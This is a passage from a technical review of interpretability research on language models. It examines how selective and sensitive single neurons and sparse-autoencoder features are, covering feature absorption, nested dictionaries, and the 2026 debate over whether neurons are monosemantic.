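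A wider model can make up for sparse activity. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained 35 small models on children's stories, varying the number of neurons per layer and how many could be active at once. When they cut the number of active neurons from 64 to 8, they needed only about 2.3 times as many neurons to keep the loss the same. Their main model has 8,192 neurons in each of its five layers, with 8 active at a time.

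To score a neuron, a language model described the passages that activate it most, then used the description to pick out which of 20 new passages activate it. Guessing gives a score of 0.5. The sparse model's neurons averaged 0.87, compared with 0.61 for an ordinary model with the same loss and 0.67 for one with the same width, so the gain comes from the sparsity rather than the width.

This score is better at detecting false alarms than misses. For example, one neuron responds to planning verbs such as "brainstorm". Even if it fired on only a tenth of them, it could still score well, because ten random passages where it doesn't fire would rarely contain a planning verb.

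The same neurons also mattered for the output. Given a story about a hungry boy who went looking for something to do, the full model predicted "eat" with probability 0.98. It kept 95% of that probability when all but 11 neurons were set to zero, and 20% when only those 11 were set to zero. For 14 of 15 other prompts, 50 neurons or fewer were enough to keep 95% of the full model's probability.

Korznikov and colleagues then trained an ordinary layer of 1,024 neurons to imitate one of the sparse layers. It imitated the sparse layer fairly accurately, but each of its neurons combined the roles of about 150 sparse ones. One neuron, for example, mixed body parts with expressions of time. A language model layer can therefore compute nearly the same function with either selective or polysemantic units. This supports Leavitt and Morcos's view that selectivity is optional, with evidence from outside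 image classification. It also shows why labels for one network's units may not fit another's, even when the two networks behave alike.

Training can also use labels directly. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes models with units for a list of known concepts and a loss that compares each unit's activity with labels on the training text. Unlike the class selectivity index, this loss penalizes misses as well as false alarms. Every output is a linear function of the concept activations, so a concept's contribution to a prediction can be calculated without ablation by multiplying its activation by its weight. Since no list covers everything in a text, the models also have units for unknown concepts, and another loss discourages these from duplicating the known ones.

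## Sparse autoencoder features that are precise but miss cases

Building interpretable units into a language model usually makes its predictions worse. A sparse autoencoder avoids this problem because it does not change the model. It is a second network that learns to express the model's activations as a sum of features, which researchers then study instead of the neurons.

Its first layer, the encoder, turns the model's activations on a token into a much longer list of feature activations, nearly all of them zero. Its second layer, the decoder, holds a direction for each feature, meaning a pattern of activity across the model's units. With *f* for a feature's activation and *d* for its direction,

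reconstruction = constant + Σ *f* × *d*

and training minimizes

loss = squared error of the reconstruction + λ × Σ *f* × length of *d*

The second term is the sparsity penalty, weighted by λ. It includes the length of *d* because otherwise the autoencoder could make the penalty negligible by making every *f* tiny and every *d* long. Rescaling a ReLU unit similarly changes its activations without changing what the network computes.

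*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) explains why the sparsity penalty should give each feature one meaning. It starts from the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons. Single neurons therefore look polysemantic. One neuron in the paper's small language model responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Any one passage contains only a few of the possible concepts, so if the dictionary is large enough, the description with the fewest active features should be the one with a feature for each concept.

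The same researchers, at the AI company Anthropic, had first tried training language models with sparse activity, but the neurons stayed polysemantic. They explain this with an example in which one neuron is either on or off and four equally common inputs are each followed by a different word. If the neuron is on for one input, the average prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, or 0.82. If it is on for two, the loss is ln 2, or 0.69, so training on next-word prediction favours a neuron that mixes two inputs. An autoencoder instead minimizes squared error, which need not favour the mixture.

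### Anthropic's checks in 2023 and 2024

Bricken and colleagues checked their features for specificity, sensitivity and influence on the output. They use "sensitivity" to mean recall and "specificity" to mean precision, which is how often the concept is present when the feature fires. This differs from the specificity used to calculate informedness.

The model had one layer with 512 neurons, and the main dictionary had 4,096 features. One feature responds to Arabic script, which a program can recognize from the characters alone. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active. That share is 25% where the feature is barely active and 98% where its activation is above 5. The monarch butterfly unit in AlexNet was far less precise across all its activations.

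The feature also misses some Arabic text. In a random sample, it did not fire on five examples of the Arabic prefix "al-" ("the"), and another Arabic feature fired in exactly those places. Over 40 million tokens, the feature's activity had a correlation of 0.74 with the presence of Arabic script. If the feature were either on or off, this correlation and a precision of 81% would imply a recall of about 68%. This estimate is rough because the feature's activations vary in strength.

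To test whether the feature influences the model's predictions, Bricken and colleagues set it to zero while the model processed Arabic text, and the predictions of the Arabic characters got worse. The autoencoder was trained without the model's output, so this is good evidence that the feature captures something the model uses.

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then a commercial model, with dictionaries of up to 34 million features. No simple program can recognize an abstract concept, so they had Claude 3 Opus rate about 1,000 activations for each of four features, scoring from 0 to 3 how well the feature's label fitted the text that activated it. The strongest activations fitted the labels very well, and weaker ones less well. The "Golden Gate Bridge" feature, for example, responded weakly to other San Francisco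 landmarks. Randomly chosen features also scored higher than neurons from the preceding layer, a comparison that researchers reopened in 2026.

*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects that most of the text that activates this feature has nothing to do with the bridge, so naming it after its strongest examples gives a false sense of security. Templeton and colleagues had argued that weak activations matter less because the largest ones have the most effect on the model's behaviour. That defence is fair when the aim is to explain an output, but it doesn't help anyone who wants to use the feature as a detector. Raising the threshold removes false alarms but adds misses, as it did for the monarch unit.

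In tests of influence, forcing the bridge feature to ten times its highest observed value made the model begin to identify itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. Raising a feature for errors in code made the model report an error in a correct program, and pushing the same feature far below zero made it give the output that a faulty program would have produced without the bug. These effects closely match the features' labels. But the forced values lie far outside the normal range, so the tests show how a feature can affect the output but don't measure how much the model normally relies on it.

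Templeton and colleagues found sensitivity hard to measure and offered only a basic check. Their Golden Gate Bridge feature fired strongly on the first sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages, which is about as central a case as they could have chosen.

Two months later, their colleagues Turner, Jermyn and Batson looked for less obvious ones in *Measuring feature sensitivity using dataset filtering*. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated 160,000 passages for their relevance to each of the four labels. Passages about the bridge were too rare to test that feature. The other three features, for brain science, transit infrastructure and tourist attractions, did not activate on most passages that were highly relevant to their labels, even though one active token anywhere in a 128-token passage counted as a hit. The brain science feature, for instance, missed a passage about why axons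 don't grow through scar tissue.

Each of the three was among the most sensitive 10% of features for its concept, but far from the top. The most sensitive feature for tourist attractions, which responds to descriptions of their history, fired on every highly relevant passage. The most sensitive one for brain science still missed some passages and seemed to respond to descriptions of experiments on people, whether or not they concerned the brain. Turner and colleagues suggest that several features share a broad topic. Near the word "brain", for example, a different feature often fired where the brain science feature did not. The recall of one feature is therefore a poor measure of how well the whole dictionary covers a concept. It is also unclear whether these features fail to fire where they should or their labels are too broad.

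### Testing a feature on newly written texts

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested for misses without a label. For each feature, they collected 15 snippets of text that activate it, including the ten that activate it most strongly. They gave these to GPT-4.1-mini, which wrote ten similar texts. The feature's sensitivity is the share of the new texts that activate it. Adding automatically written descriptions of the features to the prompt made the new texts activate the features less often, probably because some descriptions were too general.

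Their main test used an autoencoder with a million features, trained on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. They sampled 10,000 features, of which 2,061 met their conditions for testing. Most of these scored well, but scores ranged from 0 to 1.

The usual interpretability score, which measures how well a language model's description of a feature predicts its activity, had a correlation of only 0.24 with sensitivity. Among the 1,347 features with an interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 (about 6%) had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, meaning they failed to activate on at least half of the texts that should activate them. Of these 82, 23 had a sensitivity of 0.2 or less.

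Ten texts make for a coarse score, but chance can't explain most of these cases. Suppose every one of the 1,347 features really responded to 86% of suitable texts, which is about the average for a dictionary of this size. Chance alone would then give about 10 features a score of 0.5 or less, instead of 82, and almost certainly none a score of 0.2 or less. (This assumes that the ten texts are independent, although texts from a single query probably resemble one another somewhat.)

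The low scores could also have come from badly written texts. To check this, annotators compared 102 texts with a feature's real examples, without knowing where each text came from. They judged 79% of the generated texts that failed to activate the feature indistinguishable from the real examples, compared with 83% of texts that did activate it. They found only one of the 62 failed texts unrelated. The 83% figure comes from just 24 texts, so the true gap could be much wider than four points, but a large share of the failed texts clearly looked right to people.

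A feature could still depend on a phrasing or sentence position that neither GPT-4.1-mini nor the annotators noticed, in which case its apparent misses would not be errors. Even so, a description based on the feature's examples would mislead anyone who used it to predict when the feature fires.

A high sensitivity score can also be misleading, because it measures recall relative to the feature's own examples. In the invented dog example, unit B fires on only 25 of 250 dogs. If those 25 are all spaniels, a language model that saw them would describe more spaniels, and B would score 1 while missing 90% of dogs. If they are a random selection of dogs, B would score about 0.1. Tian and colleagues give the example of a feature for harmful requests, which could score high while responding to only one kind of harmful request if all its examples were of that kind.

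### Larger dictionaries and lower sensitivity

Tian and colleagues then compared 29 autoencoders trained on the same layer. Average sensitivity fell from 0.92–0.94 with 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 with a million, so the share of missed texts roughly doubled. At a given size, autoencoders that allowed more features to be active at once had higher sensitivity. Both trends remained when the researchers accounted for how often each feature fires. Sensitivity also fell with size in smaller autoencoders, across all seven designs they tested.

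These averages include only features that activated at least 15 times in two million tokens and still activated on at least 90% of their examples after Tian and colleagues cut the examples to about 20 tokens. These conditions excluded 51% of features in the smaller, 65,000-feature autoencoders and 79% in the largest ones. The remaining features were the more frequent ones that need less context. If the excluded features are less reliable, which seems likely but is untested, the real decline is steeper than the published one.

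The score also gives a text that barely activates a feature the same weight as one that activates it strongly, although Anthropic's results suggest that weak activations often have little to do with the label.

### How a narrow feature absorbs a general one

A year earlier, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, had identified the sparsity penalty as one cause of missed cases. An autoencoder with a "math" feature and an "algebra" feature should activate both on a text about algebra, since algebra is part of mathematics. But it can lower the penalty by adding the "math" direction to the "algebra" feature and leaving "math" inactive whenever "algebra" is active. The reconstruction is just as good, with one active feature instead of two. Chanin and colleagues call this feature absorption.

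The table shows a simple case in which a quarter of all texts are about mathematics, a fifth of the mathematics texts are about algebra, and the two directions are perpendicular and have length 1.

| | Separate features | With absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Features active on an algebra text | "math" and "algebra" | "algebra" only |
| Reconstruction error | 0 | 0 |
| Sparsity penalty on an algebra text | 2λ | 1.41λ |
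| Precision of "math" | 100% | 100% |
| Recall of "math" | 100% | 80% |
| Mutual information between "math" and its concept | 0.81 bits | 0.54 bits |

The penalty falls to 1.41λ because the combined direction has length √2. The "math" feature is as selective as before when measured by precision, but it has lost a third of its information about the concept. The features also look tidier, since no text now activates two of them. Someone who reads only the texts that activate "math" will find mathematics every time and cannot tell that algebra is missing.

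Chanin and colleagues produced this pattern in a toy model with four concepts, keeping each concept's frequency the same across conditions. When the concepts occurred independently, the autoencoder learned one clean feature for each. When one concept occurred only together with another, the feature for the more general concept did not fire whenever the narrower one did, while the two unrelated features stayed clean.

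One test in Gemma-2-2B used spelling, where the right answers are known. One feature seems to detect tokens that start with "S". Its F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is 0.81. But it doesn't fire on "short", where a feature for that word fires instead. Ablating the word feature had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to name the first letter. This effect disappeared when the "starts with S" component was first removed from the feature's direction, so the word feature was supplying the first-letter information that the letter feature would normally supply.

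Among the many autoencoders tested for this model, those with few active features per token tended to have letter features with high precision and low recall, while those with many tended to have the reverse. None matched a linear probe trained on the model's activations with the correct letters as labels. The sparsity penalty therefore partly determines which of the two criteria a feature satisfies.

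Chanin and colleagues define the absorption rate as the share of tokens correctly classified by the probe that every letter feature misses and for which a single other feature supplies the letter. The rate was higher in larger dictionaries and in those with fewer active features. It is probably an underestimate, because it leaves out cases where a letter feature fires weakly or several features together supply the letter. The measure also fails in later layers, where the model has already copied the letter's identity to another position, so ablating features at the original token has little effect.

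SAEBench, a set of standard tests for sparse autoencoders, avoids this last problem by replacing ablation with a direct calculation of how much each feature contributes to the probe's answer (*On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, 2025). In an example from *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026), absorption is 30% if other features cover three of a concept's ten cases in place of the main feature. The paper also infers from SAEBench results that absorption is high when few features are active.

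In the algebra example, any penalty above zero favours absorption, because both solutions reconstruct the activations perfectly. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, treat a related case in which a shared "fruit" feature replaces separate features for apple, banana and pear. Their penalty counts active features. Suppose that *k* of the specific concepts are present, and that α is the size of what distinguishes each from the family. Separate features then cost *k*λ, while a shared feature costs λ plus an error of *k*α². The shared feature is cheaper when

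λ > α² × *k* / (*k* − 1)

This formula predicted the switch point to within 15% in all 30 synthetic settings that Zhang and colleagues tested. Here the general feature survives and the specific ones disappear, which is the opposite of what happens in the algebra example.

### Nested dictionaries

*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that only the reconstruction term of the loss is directly tied to the model's behaviour. The sparsity term rewards short descriptions whether or not the model uses the same categories. One remedy is to change what the features are trained to reconstruct.

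Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, trained several nested dictionaries, the largest with 65,536 features. The first 2,048 features must also reconstruct the activations by themselves, as must the first 6,144 and each larger group. If "math" is in the first group and "algebra" is not, that group has to reconstruct the activations on algebra texts without an "algebra" feature. The error would then increase if "math" failed to fire on those texts.

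In a small model trained on children's stories, an autoencoder with 300 features had one for female words, which fired on "she", "girl", "Lily" and "Sue". In a version with 1,000 features, the corresponding feature no longer fired on "Lily", which now had its own feature. A nested dictionary with 25,000 features avoided this problem. It had a "Lily" feature as well as a general female-words feature that still fired on "Lily".

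On Gemma-2-2B, with an average of 40 active features, the absorption rate was 0.05, compared with 0.49 for a standard autoencoder of the same size. However, reconstruction was slightly worse, explaining 70% of the variance in the activations instead of 72%, and training took about 50% longer.

This nearly eliminates absorption for first letters, but Tian and colleagues found that the sensitivity of nested dictionaries also falls as they grow, so absorption is evidently not the only reason that features miss cases. Their score may also detect absorption poorly. A language model given examples of words starting with "S" will write many different ones and "short" only occasionally, so the letter feature would still score well even if it missed "short".

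### Features that disappear when the wording changes

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, test whether a feature that is active on a text stays active on a paraphrase. They studied TopK autoencoders, which keep only the *k* highest-scoring features on each input instead of using a sparsity penalty. When they increased the dictionary from 3,072 to 12,288 features and *k* from 32 to 128 in GPT-2, an old and small language model, the sensitivity of rarer features fell from 0.650 to 0.585, while that of common features fell less, from 0.998 to 0.956.

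They then varied the two settings separately. Raising *k* from 32 to 128 lowered the average sensitivity of the rarer features from 0.645 to 0.497, while changing the dictionary size made almost no difference. Both results conflict with those of Tian and colleagues, who had found that sensitivity falls with larger dictionaries and rises when more features are active.

Part of the conflict may come from the choice of features. Huang and colleagues call a feature rare if it is active on 0.5% to 5% of activation vectors, and they exclude anything rarer. In Tian and colleagues' main autoencoder, about 107 of a million features are active at a time, so the average feature fires on about 0.01% of tokens. The two studies also cover very different dictionary sizes. When Huang and colleagues enlarged a dictionary for Gemma-2-9B from 16,384 to 65,536 features without changing *k*, sensitivity fell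 from 0.672 to 0.647, which agrees with Tian and colleagues' findings.

The GPT-2 result occurs because a higher *k* admits features whose scores barely pass the cutoff, where many other features have nearly the same score. In one case, a paraphrase moved a feature from 128th, the last rank that counted, to 155th. Among active features closest to the cutoff, 94.1% dropped out after paraphrasing, compared with 0.6% of those farthest from it. Some of these losses may be appropriate, because a feature for a particular word should stop activating when the paraphrase uses another word.

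Huang and colleagues added a training term that takes the features active on a text and keeps them ranked above their closest competitors on a paraphrase of that text. On texts not used to tune the method, the sensitivity of the rarer GPT-2 features rose from 0.467 to 0.555, with almost no loss in reconstruction. These features still missed more than 40% of paraphrases. On Gemma-2-9B, where fewer features were close to the cutoff, the same term brought no improvement.

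## Single neurons in language models

Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders because single neurons in language models seemed to mix unrelated concepts. But even in early models, a few neurons seemed to represent a single concept. Partly by changing what they count, several groups came to argue in 2026 that most neurons in current models do too.

### The sentiment neuron

The best-known early example comes from Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*. They trained a recurrent network with 4,096 units to predict the next byte, roughly one character, in 82 million Amazon reviews, without labels for whether a review was positive. They then trained simple classifiers to read sentiment from the network's final state, with a penalty that pushes the weights of unhelpful units to zero. Among the units that contributed most, they found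 one that tracked sentiment directly.

With a single threshold, this unit distinguished positive from negative film reviews with 92.30% accuracy, compared with 92.88% for all 4,096 units together. If both kinds of review are equally common and equally hard to classify, the unit's classification provides about 0.61 bits of information out of a possible 1, and the full set's provides about 0.63. The other units could carry much of the same information, so these results don't establish Radford and colleagues' suggestion that this one unit contains almost everything the model retains about sentiment.

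In *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, Donnelly and Roegiest (2019) found that removing the sentiment neuron made little difference to a classifier's ability to detect sentiment and could even improve it. A classifier that used 100 random neurons did better than the sentiment neuron alone. Each of the 100 could be a poor guide by itself. If 100 independent units were each right 58% of the time, a majority vote would be right about 95% of the time. Real units carry overlapping information, so each would have to be somewhat more accurate, but none would need to be as selective for sentiment as the sentiment neuron.

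This ablation measures how much worse a classifier that takes the network's state as input performs without the neuron. It shows that the neuron isn't needed to detect sentiment, but not whether the language model needs it to predict text. Radford and colleagues came closer to testing that when they fixed the neuron at 1 or −1 while the model generated reviews. The reviews were mostly positive at 1 and mostly negative at −1, although one of the negative samples begins "Great little item". As with the Golden Gate Bridge feature, this shows that the neuron can influence the output, but not how much the model normally relies on it.

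The 92.30% accuracy also measures only saliency and doesn't rule out that the unit responds to things other than sentiment. Even its saliency depends on the text, because the network's final state, which includes this unit, is particularly sensitive to the end of a passage. The unit could misclassify a review that praises a film for three paragraphs and ends with a complaint.

*Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2023) found that a range of models represent sentiment mostly along a single direction in activation space, and confirmed by intervention that the models use this direction. A direction is a weighted combination of units, so a model could represent sentiment this way without any single unit being selective for it.

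### Neurons for grammar and words

After the discovery of the sentiment neuron, researchers looked for neurons that track other properties of language. In *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?* (2018), Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues trained classifiers to predict linguistic properties, such as a word's part of speech, from a model's activations. They ranked the neurons by their weight in the classifier and found that ablating highly ranked neurons did more damage than ablating low-ranked ones.

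These ablations are weaker evidence than they seem that the neurons selective for a property are the important ones. The survey *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* (2021) explains that the ablations were done in the probing classifier, so they damaged the same kind of prediction that had produced the ranking. The survey also describes Antverg and Belinkov's argument that a ranking needs an evaluation method different in principle from the one that produced it. In addition, the classifier's weights reflect how well a neuron helps to predict the property, which is closer to saliency than to selectivity.

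In *Discovery of Natural Language Concepts in Individual Units of CNNs*, Na, Choe and colleagues (2019) assigned concepts to units without using a fixed list of properties. They took the sentences that most activated a unit in a convolutional text network and broke them into phrases, words and parts of words. They repeated each piece until it was as long as an average sentence and fed it into the network. They then took the three pieces with the highest activations as the unit's concepts. For one unit these were "legal", "law" and "legislative", although its top sentences also included one about animal feed.

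To check the labels, they adapted the class selectivity index of Morcos and colleagues:

concept selectivity = (mean activation with the concepts − mean activation without them) / (highest activation − lowest activation)

Changing the denominator can reverse how units rank. In the invented dog example, the original index gives 0.33 to unit A, which fires on every dog and much else, and 1 to unit B, which fires on a few dogs and nothing else. The new index gives A 0.5 and B 0.1 because it accounts for missed dogs. For units that are either on or off, it equals informedness, the measure on which the monarch butterfly units scored so well.

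### Average precision and sparse probes

A more common way to rank neurons for a concept is average precision. It takes three steps:

1. Sort all the inputs by the neuron's activation, highest first.
2. At each input that contains the concept, work out the precision so far, meaning the share of inputs up to that point that contain it.
3. Average these values over all the inputs that contain the concept.

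A neuron scores 1 if every input with the concept activates it more strongly than every input without the concept. The score depends only on the order of the inputs by activation, so it doesn't depend on the scale of the activations or require a threshold.

Sparse probes, which served as a baseline in the hospital study, instead look for the few neurons that together predict the concept best.

The table compares average precision with two earlier measures and adds unit C, which fires on all dogs and all cars. Images with equal activations enter the ranking together. A unit with no relation to dogs scores 0.25.

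| Measure, for "dog" | Unit A | Unit B | Unit C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average precision | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Mutual information | 0.204 bits | 0.051 bits | 0.311 bits |
| Class selectivity index | 0.33 | 1 | 0.50 |

False alarms and misses both lower average precision, so it reflects both criteria to some extent. Here it agrees with mutual information and ranks last the only unit that fires exclusively on dogs. Unlike mutual information, it depends on whether a unit fires when dogs are present or when they are absent. A unit that fires on everything except dogs carries the full 0.811 bits of information about dogs, but its average precision is no better than chance.

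Sparse probing tests only for saliency, and a probe that uses more than one neuron can succeed even if none of them is selective. Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of dog, car and tree images. Unit C fires on all the dogs and cars, and unit D fires on all the dogs and trees. Neither is selective for dogs, since half of the images that activate it show something else. But both fire together only on dogs, so a probe that uses both units can be right every time. A sparse probe that performs well shows that a few neurons are enough to detect the concept. To learn whether any of them represents it, we have to check what else activates each one.

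### Neurons for personality traits

*Psychological Concept Neurons* (Harada and Hamada, 2026) used average precision to find neurons for the Big Five personality traits: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, negative emotionality and open-mindedness. The model was given the 60 statements of a standard personality questionnaire and had to name the one trait each belongs to. This tests whether the model recognizes what a statement is about, not whether it has a personality. The questionnaire includes reversed items, so a statement about being quiet also counts as "extraversion".

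The experiments mainly used Llama 3 8B, an open model from 2024 with about 459,000 neurons, and scored every neuron on every trait. Linear probes could read the traits from early layers onwards, but the highest-scoring neurons were most common in the middle layers.

With 12 statements per trait, a neuron unrelated to a trait has an expected average precision of about 0.25. Among 459,000 neurons, some will score much higher by chance, and Harada and Hamada don't compare their scores with those from shuffled labels. They report that the neurons for different traits overlap much less than random sets would. The low overlap is partly a result of the measure, because a neuron that ranks the extraversion statements at the top has to rank the others lower. Even neurons with random activity would therefore seldom score highly for two traits.

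To test whether the neurons have an effect, they took the top 30% for a target trait and raised their activations to a level typical of the strongest responses to that trait. They also lowered the activations of the top neurons for the statement's true trait. Then they measured how often the answer switched to the target, first in a linear probe and then in the label the model generated.

| | Probe | Generated label |
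|---|---|---|
| Neurons changed | top 30% of layer 16 | top 30% of the whole model |
| Switches to the target, at best | roughly 80% | roughly 50% |
| Switches to some other trait | few | common for several traits |

The two effects were therefore unequal. Extraversion was the easiest label to induce, and attempts to induce agreeableness or negative emotionality often produced "extraversion" instead. The effect on the label was small for conscientiousness and open-mindedness.

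The real gap is wider than the one between 80% and 50%, because the two experiments changed different sets of neurons. When Harada and Hamada changed only layer 16 and looked at the generated label, the success rate was close to zero. They suggest that distributed processing in the rest of the model counteracts the change. Alternatively, the probe may pick up a signal that the model makes little use of when it answers. In either case, a neuron's effect on a probe is weak evidence that the neuron matters to the model's output.

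Even the probe result doesn't show much about selective neurons. The top 30% of layer 16 is about 4,300 neurons, and many of them are probably little better than chance. Harada and Hamada also chose the neurons using the same 60 statements they tested them on. Changing an equally large random set would show how much of the effect depends on which neurons are changed, but they don't report this control.

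### One main job for each pole

Researchers in 2023 were generally pessimistic about interpreting single neurons. Bricken and colleagues wrote that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding, and cited an image network with a neuron that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. An OpenAI project that year could interpret only about 1.7% of a language model's neurons, even by its most generous measure.

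In January 2026, Arora, Wu and colleagues reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a model's computation can be described as sparsely with neurons as with sparse autoencoder features. This removed one reason to prefer the features, though a sparse description may still use neurons that nobody can label.

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 2026) made the stronger claim in October. Cammarata started the OpenAI project and co-discovered the circuit that introduced many researchers to superposition, but now thinks they misread it. From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job, another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood.

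A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, positive or negative. In many current models, the activation is the product of a gate and a second number that can be positive or negative. The neuron multiplies a fixed vector by its activation and adds the result to the residual stream, a running total that every layer reads and adds to. A negative activation adds the same vector with its sign reversed.

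Separating the poles makes sense because later layers can respond differently to positive and negative contributions, but it changes the count. A neuron that is positive for dogs and negative for staircases would once have counted as one polysemantic unit, and now counts as two monosemantic units. If the two poles of a neuron were independent, a rate of 90% per pole would mean that 81% of neurons had one main function on each side. The 90% figure is therefore not directly comparable with the 1.7% reported in 2023, which also came from a different model and older tools.

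The estimate comes mainly from reading the texts that activate a pole and judging whether they belong together. Cammarata attributes most apparent mixtures to "recursive generalization". One neuron first detected the letters "iy", grew to detect "diy", and later responded to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Anyone who saw only the first and last stages would call the neuron polysemantic, but each step is reasonable.

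That argument concerns whether a neuron's concepts are related, which is a weaker property than selectivity. The "iy" neuron responds to more than one concept on any ordinary list, and its selectivity for "do it yourself" would be low. The 90% figure can therefore be right even if hardly any of these neurons are grandmother cells. The figure also leaves out misses, since a pole can have a single function and still fail to respond in some of the cases that function covers.

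The result also depends on the activation threshold, as it did for the monarch butterfly unit, because counting weaker activations adds related topics. Cammarata describes a Titanic neuron that responds weakly to other voyages and steam engines. Cammarata accepts that the percentage also varies with what one regards as "one thing". When Cammarata examined smaller samples more closely and counted only strong activations, about 97% of poles were not arbitrary mixtures. Cammarata treats all these numbers as a rough guide, which seems right for a judgement this flexible.

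### Whether the weak activations can be ignored

Focusing on strong activations is easier to defend if weak ones have little effect. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion paper from Goodfire, the company where Cammarata works. They used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many separate groups of neurons, called experts. When they set the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations to zero on each pass, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%.

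This is a much better reason for ignoring weak activations than the fact that the strong ones fit a clear pattern. But it is still an average over a large amount of text, so it could hide greater damage on rare topics, just as overall accuracy hid image networks' lost ability to recognize waterfalls.

Tigges and colleagues also traced which neurons drive a given neuron and which use its output, and grouped its activations into modes by these connections. Most neurons had a single mode or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect. Exceptions included a Colorado neuron with a rare mode for tornadoes, and they concede that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

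Finally, research agents wrote descriptions of the neurons. Given a description, a judge model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is easy because random passages rarely mention any American state, so "US states" would describe the Colorado neuron nearly as well as "Colorado". A harder test replaced the neuron's strong activations with ones simulated from its description. This recovered 73% of the restorable damage from ablating the neuron. A vague description would not do that, because the simulation has to be right token by token.

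### What a neuron adds

Researchers can also judge a neuron by what it contributes. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, examines the vector that each neuron adds to the residual stream.

They put such vectors into words using the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew et al., 2026) introduced. A Jacobian is a table of derivatives, which here records how small changes inside the model affect what comes later. Averaging many of these tables gives a fixed way to translate a vector into the words it makes the model more likely to say.

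Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds "John" both when the text is about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron looks polysemantic when judged by its activations, because the two topics are unrelated, but it contributes the same thing in both cases. An automatic description based on its activations didn't mention "John".

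The two approaches can also disagree in the other direction. A neuron might fire only on texts about dogs but push the model's output toward both "bark" and "Thursday". Its activation would be perfectly selective, but its contribution to the output would be mixed.

Whether the "John" neuron represents one concept depends on how "concept" is defined. The neuron adds a name that two people (or a person and a program) happen to share. It is fair to call that one concept if the aim is to explain why the model's next word is "John". But the neuron does not represent the evangelist, and it would fail any test of selectivity for him.

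The 1% is a share of sampled cases, whereas Cammarata's 90% is a share of poles, so neither figure directly confirms the other. The rate would be 1% even if every neuron mixed unrelated concepts, provided each did so in one case out of a hundred. The result also depends on the lens. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that some text positions contribute very noisy derivatives that corrupt the J-lens's average, and they developed a version that filters out most of these. The lens could miss a second concept that it translates badly or that has no word of its own.

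Shone and Dunlap also switched neurons off. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. A neuron's label can therefore be correct even if removing that neuron alone has little effect, which fits the redundancy that other researchers found in image networks.

### Objections to the clean picture

*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), the most detailed reply so far, measures sparsity in more models. It tested 23 open models, allowing each the same 2.9% rise in loss. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but more neurons in total. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5% as the models grew, while the number needed for each token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. In the model Goodfire tested, Goodfire's rule keeps about 18% of active neurons,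 rather than 7.8%, when the count includes an expert that is always on.

These numbers make it harder to believe that anyone will explain a large model's prediction by reading neuron labels one at a time. They aren't evidence about whether each neuron has a single function, and inneratom-ai plans a separate study of the 90% estimate.

The same post also reports that neurons in experts look unusually selective, in that their strongest activations fall on few distinct tokens, but only on the tokens that the router sends them. In two mixture-of-experts models, sorting the tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router made the neurons look almost as selective. Much of the selectivity therefore comes from the sorting, since a neuron that receives only French text can hardly respond to anything else. This check has not yet been run on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert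 depends much less on the token. Cammarata reports similar results for models without experts, so the router can't be the whole explanation.

testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, asks whether neuron descriptions would hold for gibberish, attempts to get around a model's safety training, or patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt itself. Neurons that seem to serve one function on ordinary text might serve another on these. Researchers who want to use the labels to anticipate unexpected behaviour would need them to hold in such cases, so these categories would be a sensible place to start testing.

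Other researchers still find that single neurons need several descriptions or work badly as units. *NeuronScope* (2026) starts from the premise that many neurons in language models respond to distinct and often unrelated patterns, so a single description of such a neuron is too vague. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports that principal components, the combinations of neurons along which activity varies most, explain AlexNet better than its neurons do. This result may be weak evidence about current models, because AlexNet is old and Cammarata argues that later changes in architecture made neurons easier to interpret. When another early image network was retrained with such changes, at the same size and on the same data, the share of easily interpretable neurons in its last layer rose from almost none to at least 99%.

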